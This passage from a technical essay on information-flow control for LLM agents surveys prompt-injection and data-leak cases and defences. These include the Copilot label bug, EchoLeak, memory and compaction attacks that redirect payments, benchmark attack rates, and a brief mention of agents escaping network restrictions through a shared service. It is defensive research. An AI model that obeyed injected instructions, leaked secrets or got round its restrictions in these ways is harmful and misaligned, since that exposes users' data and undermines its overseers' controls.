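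In an example from Ko and colleagues, an outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its personnel agent who the best-paid person there is. A check on either answer alone might reasonably pass it, but together they give a named person's exact salary. What an agent may tell a recipient therefore depends on what the recipient already knows, and neither agent has that information. Ko and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not measure how often such leaks happen.

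### Labels that the product did not apply

On 21 January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug (CW1226324) that let Copilot Chat process emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when their organisation had set a rule to keep Copilot from using mail with that label. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and began to roll out a fix in early February. Inboxes were unaffected, but a sent reply often includes the message it answers, so incoming mail may have been exposed too.

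Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) is an administrator's account of testing the rule in their own affected organisation after the fix had arrived there. When asked about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal email but could not disclose the contents because of the label. The rule was working again, but the refusal still confirmed that the email existed.

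CPO Magazine reported that Microsoft regarded the error as a "non-issue". That is partly right, because the messages came from the user's own folders and the summaries went to that user. But the rule is meant to keep confidential text out of Copilot's context, because Copilot could then include it in a document for someone else. An attack like EchoLeak could also have extracted it.

A label can fail to protect a file even when the software has no bug. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file may be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot checks that label. Bertram also lists citations, titles and files that users upload into a prompt as things that still leak when a rule is in place. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources, but Kusenberg (2026),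 in *Copilot Created the Document*, points out that this classifies the output and does not stop Copilot from reading the input.

### What the benchmarks measure

Incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, so researchers measure rates by running agents on fixed sets of tasks. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) compares its own defence with three others and with an undefended agent, all running GPT-4o mini. AgentDojo has 629 attacked cases, in which text planted in the agent's data is meant to redirect its actions. AgentLeak has 496 attacked cases and checks whether secrets reach final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

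| Defence | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | AgentLeak: any leak | AgentLeak: leak between agents | AgentLeak: leak into shared memory | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 94.0% | 92.7% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 94.0% | 92.7% | 51.6% | 60.8% |
| IPIGuard | 15.3% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 65.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 72.2% | 48.0% | 53.6% | 59.8% |
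| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

The 94% figure includes secrets that one agent passed to another inside the system, so it doesn't mean that an outsider obtained the secret in 94% of cases. These internal transfers still matter if the second agent serves someone with less access, and a check on the final answer wouldn't detect them.

DRIFT stopped almost all the AgentDojo attacks, yet secrets still leaked in 72% of the AgentLeak cases. Faramesh blocked every attack in a third test, Agent Security Bench, but did not change the AgentLeak results at all. A vendor that reports a low rate of successful injections has therefore not shown that its agent keeps secrets.

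Ma and Schmid lowered both rates by keeping raw protected values out of the model's context and checking outgoing actions separately. They tested their own system, and its guarantees depend on someone correctly identifying which data needs protection. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks was also about nine percentage points lower than the undefended agent's.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its undefended rates are a poor guide to agents of late 2026, which developers have trained against such attacks. ReLeak is better evidence on current products because its attacks worked in the summer of 2026 against an assistant with dedicated injection defences. But it gives no rate, because the researchers were looking for attacks that worked.

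Fixed benchmarks are less informative against an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it succeeds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that such attackers have kept beating defences built into language models with little extra effort, as they did earlier against image classifiers. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. This extrapolates from past failures, and a future defence could break the pattern. The EchoLeak team has since returned with three new attacks, which fits the pattern so far.

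Attackers can also place text in an agent's saved state during one interaction so that it takes effect in a later one, perhaps when the user makes an innocent request. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests such attacks. Leading agents remained vulnerable to them even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded. Removing the memory feature may not be enough to prevent this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, and some of the agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files even after the researchers had disabled the memory interface.

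### One failure in many transfers

Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Even without an attacker, small error rates add up. If an agent wrongly releases a secret with probability p on each transfer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n transfers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

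An office assistant that sends 50 messages on each of 250 working days makes 12,500 transfers a year.

| Error rate per transfer | At least one leak in 100 transfers | In 1,000 | In 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 12% |

To keep the yearly chance of a leak to 1%, the assistant could make only about one error in 1.2 million transfers. No test with a few hundred cases can establish a rate that low.

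The benchmark figures are failure rates under attack, and most mail is harmless, so they can't be used directly in this formula. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the firm would face about 12 or 13 attacks a year. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 8% at SecureClaw's AgentDojo rate of 0.64%, and about 99% at the undefended rate of 31.5%. But the attacker decides how many messages to send. At 0.64%, an attacker who can try 108 independent variations has an even chance of success.

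Bugs in ordinary code can be easier to find by testing than a model's misjudgements. The Copilot label bug let through labelled mail in two folders until Microsoft corrected the code, and a test with one labelled message in each folder could have found it. A model's misjudgements are scattered over inputs that nobody has listed, so a correct answer to one request is weak evidence that the model will handle a differently worded one correctly.

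The firm can also reduce n, the number of transfers that depend on the model's judgement. Suppose ordinary code handles routine mail and the model decides only on replies that draw on board papers, about 250 a year. At one error per 1,000 decisions, the yearly chance of a leak falls from near certainty to 22%, which is still high for board papers.

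## Labels on a mixed context and why they keep rising

To handle the firm's routine mail, ordinary code must be able to tell which replies draw on board papers, and labels let it do so without understanding the text. A monitor outside the model keeps one label for the agent's whole context, updates it after every read, and compares it with the destination of every tool call. But the label can only become stricter, so a few reads may block most of the agent's work.

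### How labels combine

Combined data gets the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its sources, which mathematicians call the join of those labels. A subject has a high-water mark if its label is the running join of everything it has read. The label rises to the highest level reached and stays there.

Most companies have no levels like Secret, so a label for an agent can list the permitted readers instead. In *APPA*, a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its integrity. Writing ∧ for the combination of two labels, the rule is:

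(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

When an agent's context mixes two sources, only people who may read both may read its output, and the output is no more reliable than the less reliable source. If an agent reads one file that only client A may see and another that only client B may see, neither client may see what it writes next, even though neither file is more secret than the other.

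A message may go only to people in R, and a protected tool accepts a call only if t is high enough. For the office assistant, suppose the possible readers are the manager, the firm's purchasing clerk and the supplier.

| The assistant reads | Readers of this item | Integrity of this item | Label of the context afterwards | Reply to the supplier | Change to the order records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
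| the manager's request | all three | high | (all three, high) | allowed | allowed |
| the supplier's email | all three | low | (all three, low) | allowed | blocked |
| the purchase order | all three | high | (all three, low) | allowed | blocked |
| the board memo | manager | high | (manager, low) | blocked | blocked |

After the assistant opens the memo, the monitor blocks any message to the supplier or the purchasing clerk, even a one-line thank-you. The order of the reads doesn't change the final label, but it affects what the assistant can do before it reaches that label. It could have acknowledged the supplier's email before opening the memo, though it could not have given the date.

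Engineers call this steady rise label creep. It eventually stops, because each tightening removes at least one reader or lowers the integrity level. With three readers and two integrity levels, the label can tighten at most four times. After the fourth, nobody is allowed to read what the agent writes, and no protected tool will accept it.

The monitor also has to check the label that a call would produce, since one tool may both read and send. *APPA* gives the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checked only the label before the call would allow it and detect the secret only after it had been sent.

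### Why the whole context takes one label

The monitor follows the same cautious rule as for Dick's text editor, so it blocks the thank-you even though the memo had no effect on it. This seems wasteful, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no alternative for now, since tracking labels through a model is still an open problem. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use the rule in a planner called FIDES and describe it as sound but possibly too conservative.

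The difficulty comes from how models compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one. To choose the next token, a transformer repeatedly takes weighted averages over the earlier tokens, using weights called attention. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that small changes to a passage can affect the output only through the attention weights that later tokens give it. A passage that received no attention could therefore lose its label safely. But attention gives every passage at least a little weight, and the same paper proves that a passage with very little weight can still decide the output.

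Two other tests also fail. One makes a tiny change to a passage and measures how much the output's probabilities move. The measured effect contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token, so it almost vanishes when the model is confident. A memo may therefore completely determine the answer "yes" and still appear to have no influence. Confident answers are common. In one of every five outputs of Qwen3-8B, the alternatives together had a probability below 1%.

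The other test removes a passage and checks whether the output changes. This fails when the same fact appears twice. If the opening date is in both the memo and a calendar entry, the assistant can still give it after either one is removed, so neither appears to matter. Xu and colleagues scored the test on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding two more copies of a value to the prompt lowered the score from 93–97 to 54–69.

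The cautious rule is also right most of the time, at least for simple programs. Across model calls in 2,103 families of open-source repositories, only 12–14% of inputs did not reach the output. A long agent session probably contains more unused material, because an agent opens many documents to find one fact.

### Floating labels on workstations

The military encountered label creep on compartmented mode workstations, desktop computers that handled several security levels at once. Owen, Grove and colleagues (2011) explain in *PRISM* that these machines used a high-water mark for files, which raised each file to the highest level of any process that touched it. Files soon reached the top level, and people with lower clearances lost access to data that had never been secret. Users then had to keep upgrading and downgrading files, which Owen and colleagues call frustrating and risky. People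 who downgrade files all day are likely to stop checking them carefully, so label creep can weaken security as well as block work.

PRISM avoided this by labelling each byte of a document with the level of the session in which someone typed it. A small trusted program merged the edits and checked that a high-level session had not altered any low-level text. This worked because the edits were insertions and copies, which a program can trace. A program can't trace a sentence that a model composes from five documents in the same way, so the method can't label an agent's output. It could still help with the input. If the memo's author had typed the delivery date in a lower-level session, the assistant could have read the date without the rest of the memo.

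An agent has one advantage over the workstations. A file may last for years and pass through many processes, but a context usually ends with its task, and the next context can start with a fresh label.

### A simulation of label creep

Many systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context and label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much this division limits label creep. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. They distributed the calls among the agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or relayed a sensitive result, took the high label and kept it, because the simulation had no way to lower labels.

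They measured "utility loss" as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it. They compared a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, with a ring, a star, a hierarchy and five random networks. The baseline for each task was a network with exactly the connections the task needed.

With five agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive ones, the star network lost about five percentage points more utility than the baseline, the hierarchy four and the ring three, while the mesh matched the baseline. Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between connection density and utility loss was −0.96, so denser networks almost always lost less. A rank correlation doesn't show how much each extra connection helps.

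The mesh did better, even though extra connections usually make a leak easier, because each result goes straight to the agent that needs it. Agents in a sparse network pass results through intermediaries. In a star, all traffic goes through a central orchestrator. Once the orchestrator has relayed one sensitive result, it has the high label, and so does every agent that later receives anything from it. However, a mesh has more channels to watch, with 10 connections for 5 agents and 190 for 20. A random network with about 70% fewer connections came close to the mesh's performance.

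Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, instead of spreading them across many, lowered the loss in every network. For the manufacturing firm, this would mean one agent for board papers and another for suppliers. The supplier agent could then answer most mail under a low label. But it would still need the delivery date from the board agent, and that date would carry the high label.

Gregory and colleagues ran no language model. Their loss figure counts calls made under a high label, many of which a real policy would allow, and real tasks are not random networks. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for an office. The more general finding, that even the baseline lost utility, depends less on these details. Some calls need sensitive results, and better wiring can't remove the loss they cause.

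### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

One way to relieve label creep is to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for a smaller set of inputs sufficient for a response of similar quality, then generates the response again from that set alone. The new response takes only that set's labels. In tests with an agent, this method gave a more permissive label in more than 85% of cases than the baseline, which asked a model to predict the label.

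Regeneration is a sensible precaution because the model writes the final response without the omitted documents in its context. It works only if the remaining documents are enough to answer the request. The choice of documents may also reveal a little about what the system left out.

Other methods estimate influence without regenerating anything. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes in each passage shift the output, a kind of test that fails on confident answers. In tests by Xu and colleagues on the most confident fifth of outputs, it scored between 49 and 75 on their scale, depending on the model and the version of the test. Their own tool, Sightline, scored between 91 and 96. It records how strongly each part of the model attends to each input, and is trained on labelled examples to recognise which patterns indicate real use.

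Sightline lets users choose an acceptable rate of missed influences, then sets its threshold on examples where the right answer is known. In a test on 120 tool-call turns from an agent under attack, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences, averaged over episodes. An integrity policy that used Sightline's labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

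The guarantee holds only on average, and only if later calls resemble the examples. An attacker who writes part of the input has a reason to make them differ, and the attacks in this test were not designed to fool Sightline. The miss rate is also high for a system that protects secrets. If the firm sent 250 replies a year that drew on board papers, and 3.9% of them lost the memo's label, about ten would go out without a check.

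Even a perfect version of these methods would block the reply to the supplier, because the delivery date in the reply comes from the memo, so the reply should carry the memo's label. Dropping unused labels helps with the thank-you and with later, unrelated mail.

### Ways out of a block

*APPA* keeps the cautious rule for combining labels but gives the agent ways to recover when the monitor blocks a call. The paper proves that an agent can never unblock a release by reading more, because every read leaves the label the same or makes it stricter. Something outside the model has to act, such as an approved authority that permits that one call or an approved program that produces a cleaned version of the data.

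The agent can also prevent the problem by opening a branch, which is a temporary copy of its context. The branch starts with the parent's label, so branching can't remove a label the parent already has. Before the branch reads anything, the parent fixes the form of the answer, such as a date, a number within limits or a choice from a list. The office assistant could open a branch to read the memo and return one date. Code checks that the answer is a date, passes it to the main context and discards the branch's text, so the memo never enters the main context.

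This alone does not mean the date can go to the supplier. *APPA* lets more people read the date than can read the memo only if the firm has declared in advance that such answers may be shared more widely.

The developers tested the system with three models on 24 existing security tasks and 20 office scenarios of their own. Agents with full protection completed 64–77% of the security tasks and 87–91% of the office scenarios, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes. On the office scenarios, agents without enforcement completed 90–92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30–39.5% of episodes. When the developers removed the suggested remedies from one model's agent, its completion rate fell to 35%, and without branches it fell to 56.5%. Attacks still failed in both cases, so blocking provides the security, while the recovery methods let agents complete much of their work.

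These episodes repeated the same 44 designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks. Even 1,320 independent successes would be compatible with a true attack rate of about 0.2%. The guarantees also depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and sends. If nobody has described a tool, the system marks its data as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check needs the missing label. An approved program must then supply the label, or the call fails. This makes it easier for an office to introduce labels gradually when most of its files have none.

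### Labels on stored memory

A new task can start with a fresh label only if nothing from the old context carries over. Agents with memory don't meet this condition. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the assistant saves the plan to replace the supplier in its notes, the plan can return the next day without a label. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry so that it survives from one session to the next. This works only if an attacker can't change the labels by writing directly to the memory store.

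Many agents also use a model to condense their history into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how such a note can preserve an attacker's request while losing its suspicious wording and the record that it came from outside. The paper proposes that a summary may preserve information but may not gain authority that its source lacked. The system that stores the note must therefore record its source and integrity separately from the text, because the model can't be relied on to include them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to track the meaning of data through such rewriting, with a confidence score on each label, but it has to judge whether one text contributed to another, which is the same hard question as before.

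*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result as a value, its label and a short description. When the user makes a new request, the planner sees only the descriptions and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can fetch a stored value, which keeps its original label. Suppose that on Monday an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The planner never reads the invoice, so instructions hidden there can't change the plan. The account number still has low integrity on Tuesday, so the label check blocks the payment.

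To test this, the researchers split 97 tasks from AgentDojo into sequences of two to five requests. The results below are for plans that used the installed tools directly.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

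Hiding the stored values had little effect on how many tasks were completed, but the label checks reduced that number by almost half. They rejected many legitimate plans because ordinary office work often involves acting on what outsiders send. An invoice that arrives by email always gets a low-integrity label, even when it is genuine.

The checks also prevented few attacks in this test, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. Girrens and Wang note that the attack mostly targets single requests and is a weak test of text that stays in memory, so the result doesn't show that the checks are useless. But the experiment measures the drawbacks of labels much better than their benefits.

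*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets a person or a checking model raise the integrity of a stored value by confirming its exact content. It proves that no outside value can reach a sensitive tool without this confirmation. Each confirmation applies to one value and one tool, but it has no time limit and isn't tied to a purpose. If a manager confirms an account number for one payment, the agent can later use it with the same tool for a different payment.

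### Summaries of long contexts

Labels can also get lost within a single session. A model can handle only a limited amount of text, so when a context grows too long, the surrounding program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Under the cautious rule, the summary takes the label of everything it replaces, because shortening the context doesn't make it less secret or more reliable.

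Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex summarized their earlier context. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user. This gave text from documents and strangers the same standing as the user's own words. In terms of labels, the program raised that text's integrity without anyone deciding it should.

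This matters for defences that use the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, which they changed to derive new permissions for each request. They did this because the agent finished only 12% of later tasks when permissions were fixed at the start, compared with 68% when they were derived for each request. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

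A better summariser would not fully solve the problem. Fei and colleagues prove that a defence that sees only text can refuse forged records more often than genuine ones only to the extent that the two look different, so it must treat a perfect imitation of a genuine notice like the real one. They instead attach a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carry those messages unchanged past the compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the defence reads only the tagged messages. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 attacked episodes. The tags protect integrity but do not stop secrets in the summary from leaking.

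### Clearing the context

The Orange Book had a related requirement, called object reuse. When a system gives a block of memory or disk space to a new subject, that subject must not have access to anything the previous subject left there, even in encrypted form. Otherwise an Unclassified program could request a large block of storage and search it for old secrets.

An agent's context is storage of this kind, and it is easy to clear because the model's weights don't change while it runs. Once the program discards the context, the model retains nothing from it. The office assistant could start a new context for each supplier to keep their business separate. But the requirement covers only storage that a system has released. Agents deliberately keep memory and carry summaries from one context into the next, so this information isn't cleared and needs labels.

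*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes LLMbda, a programming language for agents with a "clear" command that empties the conversation and lowers its label, though not always to the lowest level. If a program clears the conversation only when the memo mentions a new supplier, an empty conversation reveals something about the memo. The cleared conversation therefore keeps the label of whatever data led to the command.

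### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

In LLMbda, a conversation carries the combined label of every message the program has sent to the model. Anything the model writes in reply, including new program code, runs under that label. The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that always finish. If the board memo changes but every input the supplier may see stays the same, the supplier sees each possible result with the same probability either way. The theorem is stated in terms of probabilities because a model chooses its words partly at random.

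If the program sometimes fails to finish, the two sets of probabilities may differ slightly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the chances that it doesn't finish with the first and second memo. The statistical distance between the results, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, is then at most

(d₁ + d₂)/2.

The theorem applies to every program in the language and does not assume that the model behaves well. A proof checker has verified it, and it covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, so there is no separate, unverified implementation that could contain errors.

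It still leaves some leaks open. When the monitor blocks a program, the fact that the program stopped can reveal one bit. One bit is usually harmless, but an outside program that keeps restarting the agent could collect the whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, another agent defence, whose retry loop ran outside its label checks. Their own agent avoids it by testing its plan on artificial data until the plan works, and only then using real data. Error messages from failed attempts therefore contain no secrets and don't raise the label.

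The LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and label checks on, whereas CaMeL completed 18 of 48 with its checks on. Part of the difference comes from endorsement, which lets the LLMbda agent mark chosen outside data as reliable when it writes its plan. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

Endorsement also explains the two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The plan endorsed the file, and the agent paid the attacker. This didn't violate the theorem, which doesn't establish that an endorsed file is trustworthy.

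The theorem also takes the labels on incoming data as given. If someone at the firm files the board memo in a folder that the supplier may read, the memo enters the context labeled as readable by the supplier, and a correctly verified agent may send it to the supplier.

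## Keeping domains apart: separate instances and hidden data

A context's label rises only when the context combines data from different domains. Designers of military systems therefore tried to keep the domains apart, so that few programs would handle more than one level and few would need an exemption. They used separate machines, one-way links and screens that show data without moving it. For agents, researchers have added designs in which the planning model never reads the data it is working on.

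### Separate machines and separation kernels

In 1981 Rushby described an idealised system in which every user has a private computer connected only to a shared file server. A Trojan horse on a Secret machine can only send what it reads to the file server, so that server is the only component anyone has to trust. Designers can add a shared printer as another small trusted machine.

US defence offices built a cruder version in the 1990s, when desktop computers became cheap. They gave each level its own computers and network, an arrangement called multiple single-level security. The operating systems didn't need to handle labels, because everything on a machine had the same label. But many people needed two or three computers, and every network needed its own cables. Combining data also became awkward. Someone writing a Secret report could not paste in a paragraph from an Unclassified file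 unless an administrator had already copied that file to the Secret network.

Rushby wanted the same isolation on a single processor. A separation kernel is a small program that divides a computer into compartments and makes each one behave like a separate machine, joined to the others only by channels the designer has listed. The kernel contains no rules about secrecy levels and leaves those to trusted programs inside the compartments. An early example, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment and took up about 5,000 words of memory. To keep it small, its designers fixed the number of compartments and the memory each one had, and let each compartment run until it voluntarily gave up the processor.

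To show that a kernel has no unlisted channels, Rushby proposed cutting the listed ones. If compartments Red and Black communicate through a shared object X, the analyst replaces X with X₁ wherever Red uses it and with X₂ wherever Black does. If the two compartments are now completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Let x be the state of the whole machine, red(x) and black(x) the parts visible to each compartment, and op an operation that the machine performs for Red. Isolation then requires that

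red(op(x)) = op′(red(x)) and black(op(x)) = black(x),

where op′ is the same operation on a machine that belongs to Red alone. Red gets exactly the result it would get by itself, and nothing changes for Black. Four further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

This idea grew into an architecture called Multiple Independent Levels of Security, or MILS, which the US National Security Agency and several contractors refined. In MILS, every component that enforces security must meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Evaluators can examine the kernel once and then each guard or encryption program separately. Some programs must still be trusted, but each does one job in its own compartment.

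The nearest equivalent for agents is one agent per domain, each with its own context, memory, tools and passwords. The manufacturing firm could have a board agent that opens board papers and a supplier agent that reads outside mail. Instructions hidden in a supplier's email might take over the supplier agent, but that agent would not have the memo. The drawback is that the supplier agent has no access to the delivery date either.

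The firm can also use Rushby's cutting test here, by switching off the declared channel between the two agents and checking whether anything the board agent does still affects the supplier agent, perhaps through a shared folder, cache or memory store. The OpenAI agents that got round their network restrictions did so through a shared service of this kind. Testing can find such paths, but unlike Rushby's proof it can't show that none are left.

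### One-way links and access without transfer

The Bell-LaPadula rules let a high-side program read low-side data, but on a network the program has to send a request down to the low side to get it. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, illustrates the problem with an office where clerks fetch folders from vaults. The Unclassified vault has its own filing clerk and holds 26 folders of different sizes. A Secret clerk fetches the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders, in that order. As positions in the alphabet, these numbers spell ENIGMA, so the filing clerk learns a Secret word even though the Secret clerk only fetched folders to read.

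Each of those requests carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. An agent that has read the board memo and then opens one of a million web pages can reveal about 20 bits, and a search query it writes itself can reveal much more. A search for "alternative suppliers" of a certain part would reveal the firm's plan even without an attacker.

One remedy is to copy the low data to the high side in advance, over a one-way link, or data diode, which can carry data in only one direction. High-side users can search the copy freely because no request leaves their network. The copy takes up storage and goes out of date, and the low side gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact.

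A high-side agent could work from a copied mailbox, copied price lists and copied reference material instead of the live web. Injected instructions would still arrive with the mail, but the agent couldn't send anything back over the one-way link. EchoLeak depended on a request to an outside address, which would have failed on a network with no outward path. The injected text could still make the agent corrupt internal records. The agent couldn't answer the supplier either, so someone would have to carry its reply down to the low side.

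Access-only solutions let a person work with several domains from one desk without moving data between them. Starlight, developed by Australia's defence science organisation and the company Tenix, used special hardware to let a user in a High session work with the Low network in a window, while no data flowed from High to Low. Only the user's memory connected the two domains, and the star-property doesn't apply to people.

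An agent can't take that user's place, because whatever the window shows goes into the agent's context, and anything the agent then types into the low window may carry what it saw on the high side. Access-only solutions do suit a manager who supervises one agent per domain. The manager can read the date in the board agent's window and type it into the supplier agent's window, but then the manager is doing part of the assistant's job.

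### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed a different kind of separation, which splits a single agent into two models. The privileged model has the tools and plans the work but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the privileged model calls the quarantined one to extract an email address from a message. The surrounding program stores the address under a variable name, which the privileged model can use in later tool calls without seeing the address. The two models resemble Rushby's compartments, and the surrounding program resembles his kernel.

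The planner never reads the supplier's email, so an instruction in the email can't add a tool call, but it can still change the content of calls already planned. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, injected text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which is then sent as planned. Preventing this requires labels on the stored values and a check before anything is sent. The check can leak information about the notes if an attacker sees refused requests in full, because the contents of those requests may depend on the notes. In the paper's model, revealing only which tool was refused is harmless.

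### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the pattern. The privileged model writes a complete Python program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and applies a security policy at each tool call. For example, a policy can forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

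Those records can miss a value's dependence on a step the program skipped. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a program that resets a variable only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the reset, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The paper also reports that CaMeL treated untrusted values as trusted once a program had inserted them into longer text.

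In the same researchers' tests, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on. When they turned the checks off, it completed 32 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5.

They also sorted the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks by what would stop the attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a step that a plan for the user's task would not contain, so planning in advance normally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan already includes a step the attack can use, such as a payment, so defence depends on label checks. With those checks off, two attacks in the first group still succeeded. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let the attacker choose among them through the file.

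### FIDES and the supplier's email

FIDES, the planner from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, hides less data, putting a tool result into a variable only when showing it would raise the label of the planner's context. A quarantined model can answer questions about hidden variables, and its answers go into new variables. The planner can also inspect a variable directly, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

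The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software enforces the type while the model is writing. FIDES records the type in the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers at the bottom to free text at the top. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email, because an attacker controls only one bit of it and has no room for instructions.

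Suppose the manager tells the office assistant to answer the supplier's latest email, and its standing instructions state that delivery dates are in the board memo. FIDES could proceed like this:

| Step | What the planner gets back | Who may read the value |
|---|---|---|
| Read the latest email | the sender's address and the name EMAIL | manager, clerk, supplier |
| Ask the quarantined model whether EMAIL is about a delivery date, a price or something else | the name TOPIC | manager, clerk, supplier |
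| Inspect TOPIC | "delivery date" | manager, clerk, supplier |
| Open the board memo | the name MEMO | manager |
| Ask the quarantined model for the delivery date in MEMO | the name DATE | manager |
| Send the supplier "We need the parts by DATE" | sent or refused | depends on the policy |

The planner never reads the email or the memo. TOPIC comes from untrusted text, so the firm has to set a policy that treats a choice among three topics as safe to act on. An injected instruction to attach board papers could at worst make the quarantined model pick the wrong topic. The email also can't influence the date directly, because the quarantined model reads the memo in a separate call.

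A strict secrecy rule blocks the last step, the reply to the supplier, because only the manager may read DATE. The FIDES researchers used a more lenient email policy in their tests. It lets private data go to an outsider if the planner decided to send it in a trusted context, a condition called robust declassification. This would allow the reply, but it would also let the planner send all of MEMO. The policy keeps an attacker from causing the release but doesn't check whether the content is suitable. A policy that let only a date pass from the memo to the supplier would be much tighter. FIDES can express limits by type, but the researchers left typed answers out of their benchmark runs.

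FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. It controls the values that tool calls carry, but the planner's choice of calls may still reveal something to an observer. Its developers considered full noninterference too restrictive for practical use.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

In May 2025, the developers compared FIDES with a basic planner, which reads every tool result directly. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either. AgentDojo still counted a few as successful, but on inspection these were calls the policy had blocked or harmless actions it had allowed.

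This result depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a firm can't do with attacks it hasn't seen. Their rule for payments also ignored the labels of arguments, so it would have allowed a payment to an account number from a forged invoice if the planner had decided to pay without reading the invoice.

The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

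| Model | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

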